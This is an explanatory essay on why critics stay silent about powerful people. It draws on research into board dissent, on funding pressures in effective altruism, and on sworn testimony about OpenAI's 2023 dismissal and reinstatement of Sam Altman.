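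People in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how much this uncertainty matters. One participant said that people who sign non-disclosure agreements tend to find the legal ambiguity so uncomfortable that they share almost nothing about the organisation. Another had signed OpenAI non-disclosure agreements at least three times, for a short job and two visits, and thought this was reasonable, but considered non-disparagement agreements a much bigger problem. They may disagree partly because a visitor's agreement is probably much narrower than a departing employee's.

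### Patronage

Patronage is support that someone can choose to give or withhold, such as an investment, a grant, an introduction or a reference. A founder may need money from investors who admire a leader the founder used to work for. A researcher may need a grant from a foundation whose strategy they think is mistaken, and almost anyone changing jobs may need a good reference from a former boss. None of these people has promised to keep quiet, so a court has no agreement to void.

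Harm of this kind is also hard to detect. Suppose a foundation turns down 80 percent of applications, and criticising it halves an applicant's chance of success from 20 to 10 percent. The critic will probably be rejected either way, so they can't tell from a rejection whether the criticism mattered. The foundation's staff may not know either, if the criticism only made them slightly less enthusiastic about the applicant.

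How much patronage discourages people from speaking up depends largely on how many patrons there are and whether they judge people independently. A founder who annoys one of fifty independent investors can approach the other forty-nine. If the investors trust each other's opinions, or a field has only two or three large funders, annoying one of them could end a career. A bad reference can do similar damage in an industry where a handful of companies employ most of the specialists and their managers know each other.

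Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. On its main discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer described people as particularly nervous about criticising the movement's few large funders, whose opinions seemed closely correlated. Someone who does not know the funders well may feel that upsetting one would mean a lifetime ban from almost all senior positions in the movement. The writer had done some funding work, knew many of the funders personally and respected most of them, but was still nervous around them, and blamed the situation more than the people. The writer also suggested that even a 3 percent chance of causing resentment might make honest criticism of a manager seem not worth the risk.

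The writer also suspected that the people best placed to criticise usually stay quiet, while the loudest critics have less to lose and tend to know less. One commenter agreed that power was part of the problem, and had met many people who did not find longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a major priority) particularly plausible but had decided it was not smart to say so. The commenter thought their silence was rational, since they had little to gain by speaking and possibly much to lose.

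Others described different experiences. A blogger who regularly criticises effective altruism reported being invited often to speak at its events and finding more openness to criticism there than in many other communities, but had sometimes been frightened and could not rule out being penalised in future. In a separate discussion, a commenter recalled a group presenting substantial criticism to an organisation, which responded respectfully and then made substantial reforms. Another commenter had never encountered the fear that a popular post described, and asked anyone who had encountered it to send details privately. One complaint was instead that some researchers ignored outside criticism, which would make critics feel futility more than fear.

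The disagreement may arise partly because people were criticising different things. The commenter who recalled the reforms noted that the well-received examples were mostly private, concerned tactics or strategy, and did not single people out. Doubts about a funder's judgement are more personal. The blogger may also have depended less on the funders than someone waiting for a grant.

Public forum comments cannot show how common the fear is, because the most frightened people are the least likely to post, and people who have never felt it may see no reason to. One of the doubters asked why worried critics did not write anonymously. Staying anonymous is harder in a small field, where a funder may be able to guess a critic's identity from the details that make the criticism convincing.

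## Why do board members keep quiet about a chief executive they can dismiss?

A board can dismiss its chief executive, but a director with doubts has only one vote and has to win over colleagues who may admire the chief executive or be hiding doubts of their own. Directors may therefore keep quiet even though they do not report to the chief executive and would seem to have less to fear than employees do.

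### Seats and information

Management often strongly influences who becomes a candidate for the board. Directors may therefore owe their seats to the chief executive they are supposed to judge, and may need that person's support to stay on the board.

Management also decides most of what a board discusses. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, cite a survey of 204 Chinese companies in which chairs put 88 percent of proposals on the agenda, while managers and large shareholders sponsored the rest. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of Israeli companies and found that boards were given only one option for 99 percent of the issues they discussed. A director who sees a single plan, supported by management's own figures, may feel uneasy without being able to say what is wrong, and may have to ask the chief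 executive for solid evidence.

A chief executive may also share more with a friendly board than with a hostile one. Directors who want to hear about problems early therefore have a reason to seem friendly, since a director who is openly suspicious may be told less.

*Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* argues that directors with good connections to other companies' boards are better monitors because they are better informed and have more of a reputation to protect. But these directors also have more colleagues they could offend by speaking up.

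### Warther's model of a board vote

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modelled a board whose members each have their own information about the chief executive. In the model, a director who votes for dismissal keeps their seat if the majority agrees and loses it otherwise. Allies therefore help a critic even more than in the shared-punishment example, where extra critics reduced the harm to each but never removed it.

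As a simplified example, suppose a board consists of the chief executive and four outside directors. The chief executive votes to stay, so dismissal requires the votes of three of the four outsiders. One of them is sure that the chief executive should go, would gain b from the dismissal, and would lose k by being on the losing side. This director thinks that each of the other three will independently vote for dismissal with probability p.

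If all three do, the motion passes whatever the director does. If exactly two do, the director's vote decides the matter, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p). If only one or none does, the motion fails and the director is out. The probability of that is (1 − p)²(1 + 2p). Voting for dismissal is therefore worthwhile only if

b × 3p²(1 − p) > k × (1 − p)²(1 + 2p).

| Chance that each colleague votes for dismissal | Chance that the director's vote decides | Chance that the motion fails anyway | Gain needed to justify the risk |
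|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 90% | 9.3 times the loss |
| 50% | 38% | 50% | 1.3 times the loss |
| 80% | 38% | 10% | 0.27 times the loss |

Independent directors usually own few shares, so they may gain little from a better chief executive. If the gain is half as large as the loss, a director should vote for dismissal only if each colleague is at least 70 percent likely to do the same. If four directors all want the chief executive to go, but each thinks any given colleague is only 60 percent likely to vote for dismissal, all four would vote to keep the chief executive.

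A board like this can look united until the day it acts. A collapse in profits that every director can see may be more likely to lead to a dismissal than equally bad news that each director learns alone. Directors can sound out colleagues before the vote, but a colleague who is loyal to the chief executive may report the conversation. They can also wait for a board more likely to support them, as Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, later testified that he had done before moving against Altman.

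### Isolation on other boards

Directors who win against a chief executive may still suffer for it on other boards, a risk that Warther's model leaves out. Westphal and Khanna (2003), in *Keeping Directors In Line*, studied American directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over management, such as separating the jobs of chair and chief executive. These directors had often got their way, but they tended to experience "social distancing" on the other boards where they sat. For example, fellow directors might leave them out of informal meetings or stop asking for their opinion. Directors who had been through this were less likely to take part in such changes again.

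Nobody has to remove a director to punish them this way, and those who do it may work for companies that weren't involved in the original dispute. It is also hard to prove, because the evidence comes from directors' survey answers and some of those who pushed for reform may have been difficult colleagues for other reasons. Still, they later became less willing to support reform, as one would expect if the treatment deterred them.

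Directors may also misjudge how alone they are. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of more than 200 midsized public companies for a 2005 paper, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They found that directors tended to underestimate how much their colleagues shared their concerns about the company's strategy. This made them less likely to raise those concerns, and struggling companies were then more likely to keep the same strategy. In the model's terms, the directors' estimate of p was too low. A director who could lose twice as much as they could gain by speaking would stay silent if they thought p was 50 percent, even if it was really 80 percent, which would make speaking worthwhile.

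The magazine also describes a group called PEERS, whose board was going along with something unlawful until one member objected. Several others quickly agreed with her. Her objection showed that members had misjudged what their colleagues thought, but the turmoil that followed between her and other members was the beginning of the end for the group.

Westphal and Bednar asked directors about strategy, which is easier to criticise than a person. Directors probably find it harder to tell a colleague that they doubt the chief executive's honesty or competence, so they may misjudge each other's views on that subject even more, though the survey cannot confirm this.

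### How often directors openly disagree

Boards rarely let outsiders watch them, so most of the direct evidence comes from two countries with unusual records. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied a year of minutes from each of nine Israeli companies in which the state had a controlling stake, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. The companies had between a few dozen and more than 10,000 employees, according to the NBER's summary of the study, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012).

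Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that the boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3 percent of the time. But the boards asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on 8.1 percent. At 63 percent of meetings, the board did one of these things or departed from the chief executive's position at least once. Counting only votes would miss most of this activity. Minutes can also omit arguments that everyone would rather forget, and a government with a controlling stake may run its boards differently from private shareholders.

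In China, a 2004 rule required listed companies to disclose how independent directors voted, who dissented and why. Neither the United States nor any other major market publishes this information. Jiang and colleagues collected every case from 2004 to 2012 and found 859 proposals, at 609 meetings, on which at least one independent director abstained or voted no. They estimate that such votes occurred at about 0.6 percent of board meetings. Only 5.9 percent of independent directors ever cast one, and most of those did so once.

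In about two-thirds of the cases, only one director dissented. The typical board had nine members, three of them independent, and 92 percent of the disputed proposals passed anyway. This does not fit Warther's model well, since in that model a director who expects to lose should keep quiet. These directors must have had some other reason to object.

One reason directors dissented is that people outside the board could see the vote. Press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dissent, its share price fell by as much as 2.6 percent on average, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. A director could therefore alert shareholders even without winning the vote. Dissent also protected the director. When the regulator punished a company, 43.9 percent of its independent directors were penalized too, but Jiang and colleagues estimate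 that dissenting on a related proposal cut the risk to about 31 percent. Where votes are secret, a lone dissenter gains much less by annoying the chief executive.

When one independent director objected, the regulator tended to treat all of the board's independent directors alike, so colleagues who had voted in favour seem to have received much of the same leniency. The estimate for colleagues is less certain, but if it is right, the directors faced a volunteer's dilemma, in which they all benefited if one of them objected but only the objector had to face an angry chair.

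### What happens to directors who dissent

Chinese independent directors who dissented were more likely to leave the board before their term ended: 10.7 percent did, compared with 7.1 percent of those who did not dissent. When Jiang and colleagues compared directors on the same board, they found that dissent roughly doubled the odds of an early departure. Companies reappointed 44.6 percent of dissenters and 55.6 percent of other directors. The risk of leaving early fell mostly on directors who were young or little known.

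A director might leave because the company alarmed them rather than because it wanted them out. Jiang and colleagues could not rule this out, but the dissenters apparently were not retiring from board work in general. Those who sat on several boards lost an average of 0.40 seats at other companies, while their fellow directors there lost 0.42.

Juan Ma and Ithai Stern of the business school INSEAD, quoted in Roberto's *Boards of Directors* (2018), found that directors who dissented were more than twice as likely as other directors to be dismissed from the board. The risk was greater for women than for men.

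These risks are real, but much smaller than in Warther's model, where ejection is certain. Nearly nine in ten of the Chinese dissenters served out their term. A director who thinks a company is heading for disaster could reasonably accept those odds, especially if the job pays little. The average Chinese director in the study officially earned about $6,840 a year from the board seat.

Researchers disagree about whether dissent helps a director's career elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years than colleagues on the same board. The gain went mainly to little-known directors, who may have become better known by objecting publicly. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directors altogether, and estimated the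 loss at more than 10 percent of annual income. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* also found that vigilant directors in China tended to lose directorships and got no long-run reward, possibly because companies there prefer lax monitors.

The findings may differ partly because the researchers counted different kinds of dissent. Jiang and colleagues used binding votes by individual directors, whereas Ma and Khanna used opinions that a board's independent directors issued jointly. The two kinds may also attract different directors.

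Levit and Malenko (2014) offer another explanation in a theoretical paper, *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*. They argue that the market can reward directors for a reputation for siding with either shareholders or management, depending on how well companies in general are run. Ambitious directors have a reason to show independence if most boards want independent-minded colleagues, which makes boards stronger still, but they have a reason to be compliant if most boards prefer that, which makes weak boards weaker. A director in a small industry where every board admires the same chief executive would have a reason to be compliant.

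### Do quiet boards simply agree?

A board that almost never votes against its chief executive may have nothing to object to. Directors can raise their doubts before the vote and either get the plan changed or change their minds. Managers can also drop proposals they expect the board to dislike. In both cases, the vote is unanimous because the board's oversight has already worked.

Directors may also be right to defer. Suppose that 95 of every 100 proposals are sound and that a director can tell a sound proposal from a bad one 80 percent of the time. The director will doubt 19 of the sound proposals and 4 of the 5 bad ones, so only 4 of the 23 doubts, or 17 percent, are justified. Directors who understand this will often vote for a proposal they doubt, even if they fear no one. Deferring does not require silence, though, because they can still ask questions before voting.

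Some evidence suggests that managers screen what they propose. When Jiang and colleagues compared directors voting on the same proposal, those in their second term were more likely to dissent. When they compared across companies, this difference disappeared or slightly reversed. They attribute this to managers bringing fewer dubious proposals to boards whose directors are ready to object. Some quiet boards may therefore be among the strongest. In a 2013 post about their own study, Khanna and Ma write that Chinese boards probably work harder to settle disagreements first because their companies must disclose dissent, so directors elsewhere may dissent more often than the Chinese figures suggest.

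Some differences between directors also look more like differences of opinion than of courage. In Jiang and colleagues' data, directors who ran other companies were the least likely to dissent, perhaps because they sympathised with management. Lawyers were the most likely, presumably because they knew how a fraud could harm them.

Agreement with proposals cannot explain all of directors' silence. The most useful evidence compares directors voting on the same proposal, which holds its quality constant. Chinese independent directors could serve only two three-year terms, so only those in their first term could hope for reappointment. On proposals that divided the independent directors, the average rate of dissent was 34 percent, and first-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors. The difference remained after Jiang and colleagues controlled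 for industry experience. If first-term directors had simply found the proposals more convincing, it is hard to see why their chance of reappointment should matter.

The timing of dissent also suggests that directors hold back. Ma and Khanna looked at the 60 days before either the director or the board's chair, who is usually the dominant figure in a Chinese company, left the board. These periods made up 4 percent of the average director's tenure but contained 27 percent of the dissent, so directors dissented almost nine times as often per day as at other times. Good screening would not suddenly fail two months before somebody left. However, a crisis might cause both the departure and the dissent, and some directors may have left because of the dispute, so the timing alone does not prove that they had been holding back.

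A third test examined how directors voted when they had more reason to expect a penalty for staying silent. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that Chinese independent directors became more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalised someone in their board network for negligence, and that the effect was long-lasting. The penalty may have taught them what to look for, but it also made approval riskier, which suggests that they had cast some of their earlier votes for convenience.

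These results come from the small minority of meetings where somebody objected. They show that incentives affect who speaks, but they don't show how many unanimous votes included a director with unspoken doubts. Most of the disputed proposals in Jiang and colleagues' sample were about matters such as investments, accounting or deals with related companies, and voting against a loan guarantee is a much smaller step than voting against the chief executive. Only 13.7 percent concerned the choice or departure of directors and officers.

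Directors may also keep quiet out of gratitude. The published version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015) emphasises reciprocity, meaning that directors support top management because they feel indebted for their seats. It found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left the board. A new chair could punish them just as easily, so gratitude seems to explain this better than fear does. Gratitude is a weaker explanation for why directors dissent more in their second term, when they owe their chair at least as much as before but can no longer hope for another term. Since both motives seem to keep directors quiet, a rule that made them harder to remove would do little about the silence that comes from gratitude.

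## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, the company agreed to take him back.

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which lawyers questioned many of the people involved in the dismissal under oath. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, who was chief scientist and a director in 2023, gave a deposition (sworn testimony outside court) on 1 October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026.

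The witnesses had their own interests. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023, have each since founded an AI company. But Sutskever also still owned part of OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman therefore went against his financial interest in at least one respect.

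### A year of waiting

OpenAI's board was unusual because it belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its purpose was to put the public good before profit. Besides Altman and Sutskever, the directors were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time "it didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession for different reasons.

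The board had six directors, and Altman and Brockman were likely to oppose the dismissal, so all four of the others had to support it. Two more directors friendly to Altman would have tied the vote four to four. Sutskever's patience fits Warther's model of a board vote.

Reuters reports that Sutskever discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". But Murati was not a director, and Sutskever had little contact with Toner or McCauley. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that one starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her. She has said that the directors had already had difficulty getting accurate information from Altman for years. Some of the directors who voted to remove Altman may therefore have had similar doubts for a long time without comparing them.

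Sutskever's dealings with Altman in October 2023 show how hard it would have been to guess his opinion of Altman. Toner had co-written a research paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI and praise its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, that he discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that he supported the idea at least at one point. He may well have meant it, but Altman would have had little reason to suspect that a director who agreed with him about Toner had spent a year wanting him gone.

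### The 52-page memo

After Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns, they asked him for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that he believed this at the time and thought the board should dismiss Altman.

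Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included her written feedback on Altman, and one section of the memo had the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". If Altman did retaliate, even one of the company's most senior executives could suffer for criticising him. Sutskever had not asked the colleague who reportedly attended Murati's meetings with Altman about the alleged retaliation. Altman has rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

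Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

The secrecy made the memo's claims hard to check. For example, the memo claimed that Altman had misled Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about a safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked Kwon. He suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but did not know whether anyone had. When a lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him and he had fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

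Murati's position was less clear than the memo made it look. In 2024 her lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, and said she had given it only feedback that Altman already knew about. At the trial, she testified that he was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. These statements are compatible, since an executive can want the board to restrain a leader without wanting it to dismiss him. The directors may have taken her complaints as support for a dismissal she never asked for.

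Toner remembers the complaints going further. In a May 2024 interview, she said that two executives, whom press reports identified as Murati and Sutskever, had told the board in October 2023 about experiences they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before". According to Toner, they used the phrase "psychological abuse", said Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, and saw no point in giving him more feedback. She added that they had since tried to play down what they said. Sutskever's lawyer also denied in 2024 that Sutskever had approached the board, which is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony that he reached out to her.

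### A dismissal with almost no explanation

Toner said that once the four directors had decided to dismiss Altman, they were sure he would do everything he could to stop them if he found out. They told almost nobody except their lawyers. Murati learned of the decision the evening before, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had no warning.

The board then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. The statement gave no examples. Brockman quit in protest, and Murati became interim chief executive, then moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023). Publishing the screenshots might have helped the board's case, but would probably have exposed Murati as their source while she was running the company.

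Sutskever misjudged how the staff would react. He testified that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", although a newspaper had reported that he expected them to cheer. He had spent a year waiting for the right board but had apparently given much less thought to the employees. He later described the process as rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she might be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that point. Whether the complaints about Altman were true would hardly have mattered to an employee who had heard only that the board was willing to let the company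 be destroyed.

The board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks were very brief, and his understanding was that practical obstacles ended them.

Each side later described pressure from the other. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her testimony is stronger evidence of what the directors heard than of what anyone said on the calls. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's claim that a company lawyer tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

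### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November, employees began signing a letter threatening to resign unless the directors stepped down and Altman and Brockman returned. Microsoft had offered to hire all the employees. In the end, 738 of about 770 signed, or 96 percent, which matches the "over 95%" that OpenAI's next chair, Bret Taylor, later cited. Lower figures in press reports date from earlier that day, when people were still signing.

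Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply" regretted his role and was threatening to quit unless the board, which he still sat on, resigned. He explained in court that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*. According to the Observer, he called his reversal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

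He did not testify that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty. He had done more than any other director to build the case against Altman, and anyone who saw his name among the signatures in 2023 might reasonably have concluded that he no longer believed it.

The company agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined it. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The staff did not get everything their letter had demanded, because D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on the board. Still, they got Altman's dismissal reversed by a board that had the legal power to ignore them.

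The volunteer's dilemma would not lead us to expect so many signatures, because each of the 770 people could have left the signing to the other 769. But signing involved little risk, since Microsoft's offer meant that even those who carried out the threat to quit would have jobs. Employees could also see from the names how many others had signed, so people with high thresholds could wait until a few hundred colleagues had joined.

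After that, it was probably safer to sign than not to. Suppose that a returning leader treated everyone who had not signed as a critic, and split 30 units of harm among them as in the shared-punishment example. If half of the 770 employees had signed, the other 385 would each suffer about 0.08 units. If 738 had signed, the remaining 32 would each suffer more than 0.9, about twelve times as much. Sharing the harm protects critics when many speak, but it also means that the last few face more pressure to fall silent or conform. Nothing published shows that Altman punished anyone for not signing, but employees had to decide before they could know whether he would.

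### Toner's account of fear

In the May 2024 interview, Toner gave three reasons for the staff's response. First, people inside the company heard that there were only two options, Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or OpenAI's destruction. Second, many had something to lose. Some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employees' shares, and others loved their team or cared about the work. Third, she said people had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared he would make their lives miserable if they opposed his return and he came back anyway.

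The third reason bears most directly on silence and has the least public evidence. Toner did not name the people who had suffered retaliation or describe what had happened to them. Online critics of the interview objected that a journalist could probably find five employees at almost any large company who would say anonymously that they feared its chief executive. The critics wanted specific incidents with documents, or named witnesses. That standard is fair for judging Altman, but frightened people would find it hard to meet, especially when OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened many former employees' shares.

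The memo's section on retaliation against Murati gives Toner's account some support, since Sutskever wrote it before there was a staff letter to explain away. But it concerns only one executive, and Sutskever relied on her own account. We cannot infer from it whether hundreds of engineers who seldom dealt with Altman were afraid of him.

Toner's claim that the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, reported by Fortune (2024), is easier to assess. Altman does not seem to have disputed it, but he and others suggested that the launch had not looked important enough to report because nobody expected the product to become so popular. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not hearing of the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

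Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had failed to tell it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI replied that the fund had been in his name temporarily, to get it started quickly, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. Toner gave no details about the safety processes.

Toner's most serious accusation was that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after her paper came out. According to press reports citing anonymous sources, he left the misleading impression that McCauley wanted Toner to go. The directors reportedly discovered this by comparing notes, which they have not published. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

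### Private and public accounts of Y Combinator

Toner also claimed that Altman had been fired from his previous job as president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. In this and several other episodes, people's private accounts of Altman differ from what others have said publicly.

In November 2023 the Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that Y Combinator had asked Altman to leave. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that partners had begun to lose faith in him as he spent more time at OpenAI, and that the firm's leaders had asked him to resign. But Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, told the Journal that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had agreed immediately. After Toner's interview, Graham said the firm had told Altman he could not run both organisations, and Altman had chosen OpenAI.

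In all these versions, the leaders of Y Combinator made Altman give something up, but the versions differ on whether the reason was a lack of time or a lack of trust. Graham put his name to his account, which makes it easier to hold him to it, but someone who wants to stay on good terms with a powerful former colleague also has a reason to describe a departure kindly. The anonymous sources were freer to be frank, but also to be unfair.

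Sutskever's memo shows how such a story can circulate among insiders without anyone checking it. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for behaviour like that described in the memo. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. If insiders are too nervous to discuss a leader openly, they may come to believe false accusations that one phone call would have corrected, as well as true ones.

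In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to these questions in a New Yorker investigation of more than 16,000 words, whose headline was a question about whether Altman could be trusted. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) credits Altman with cooperating and giving them many interviews. The host of WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* says the two reporters see the dismissal as a key to understanding Altman's leadership.

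Sworn testimony shows the contrast between private and public statements most clearly. Sutskever privately told the directors that they should dismiss Altman, then publicly demanded his return. Murati gave Sutskever material for a case against Altman, then worked to bring him back. Neither necessarily lied, because people can think a leader is dishonest and still want him reinstated if they expect his absence to be worse. But an outsider who relied on their public positions in November 2023 would have had little idea how critical of Altman they were in private.

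### What the new board and Altman replied

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. It said the board had acted within its broad discretion, but too quickly, "without a full inquiry" and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

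Both sides can find support in this. WilmerHale concluded that the board's brief public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Taylor told reporters the review had found the old board acted in good faith. But conduct that does not require a board to dismiss someone could range from honest to seriously misleading, and the summary does not specify where Altman's conduct fell. Companies often keep such reports private, and OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders have had to rely on a summary issued by a board that had just expressed full confidence in Altman.

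WilmerHale also found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Murati likewise testified that her own issue was "about Sam creating chaos" and not about safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Toner's complaint about safety processes was partly that the board could not trust what Altman told it about them. A board could have that worry without believing that any product was unsafe.

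When Toner and McCauley repeated their criticisms in The Economist in 2024, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the claims and had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. This is first-hand evidence of how he behaved towards a new board when he knew people were watching him closely, but it is weak evidence of what he had told the old board.

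Altman testified at the trial that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Ortutay and O'Brien report. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he attributed the dispute with the directors to misunderstandings and said he had not been trying to deceive them. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". The disagreement is hard to settle because Altman can offer an innocent explanation for each incident, while the directors' case rests on the number of incidents.

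No court has decided whether Altman misled his board, although the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI produced sworn accounts of the dismissal. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, and it did not rule on their merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The claims were in any case about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a profit-making business.

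### Why did so many people sign?

The best-supported explanation is that people believed the company would collapse without Altman. Sutskever and Murati both said so under oath, and executives had told the board the same during the crisis. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". This belief also explains how people who had serious complaints about Altman could support his return.

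Toner objects that the choice between Altman's return and the company's destruction was a false one, but it could become real if enough employees believed it. A company of 770 might survive losing 50 people who admired its former leader, but would be unlikely to survive losing 738. Each new signature made collapse more likely if the board refused, which gave the next person a better reason to sign. As in the shared-punishment example, more than one outcome may have been possible with the same private opinions.

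The planned share sale could have had a similar effect. Suppose an employee would have paid $100,000 to have a different chief executive, but owned $1 million in shares that would become worthless if the company collapsed. That employee would want Altman back if they thought his absence raised the chance of collapse by more than 10 percentage points. The timing fits, because the dismissal immediately put the sale in doubt. But nobody has published figures showing whether people with more shares signed sooner, and Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own equity that weekend. The sale also cannot explain why employees with few or no shares would sign.

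Fear of Altman explains some of these events better than others. It fits the period before the dismissal, when the executives, by Toner's account, had not felt comfortable speaking and the directors hid their discussions from him. The dismissal ended his formal power over anyone at OpenAI, which should have made criticism safer, but someone who was afraid of him still had no obvious reason to feel safe. Under both outcomes in the letter, he would have been in charge, either at OpenAI or in the new unit he was to lead at Microsoft. Fear more plausibly explains the last hundred signatures than the first hundred, because the early signers could not yet know that he would win.

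Employees' lack of information probably mattered too. Most had only a one-sentence accusation from the board to weigh against their own experience of a successful company. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors had meant well but had a duty to give everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, pressed them for a fuller justification. A better explanation might have won over some of the staff. But Sutskever had written all 52 pages himself and still signed, so evidence against Altman would not have been enough for people who worried mainly about the company's survival.

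It is unclear how much pressure people were under to sign the letter. The reported phone calls may have been intimidating, or they may have been ordinary attempts by a dismissed executive to win support. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes text messages in which Murati and Altman discussed when to send the letter. Altman was therefore involved, but that is different from forcing anyone to sign. People may also have felt pressure from colleagues who asked why their name was missing, even if nobody organised it.

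Murati's position probably affected what other people did. According to Field, Toner criticized Murati's silence during the crisis and said that "she was the wind". Toner presumably meant that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, even though her own choice would help decide the outcome. If Murati, as interim chief executive, had said publicly what she later said in court, some employees might have hesitated. Murati could reply that speaking out would have meant arguing for a dismissal she did not want.

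Many people presumably signed the letter because they supported Altman. The complaints in the public record come almost entirely from executives and directors, who dealt with him directly. An engineer who had met him a few times might have found him impressive and had no concerns to withhold.

Farrow has a harsher explanation for why insiders with doubts stayed silent. He thinks many of them risked little by speaking but lacked the conviction to do it. He may be right, because senior AI researchers can usually find another well-paid job, and Microsoft had offered one to everybody at OpenAI. If so, stronger legal protection would not have made these people speak.

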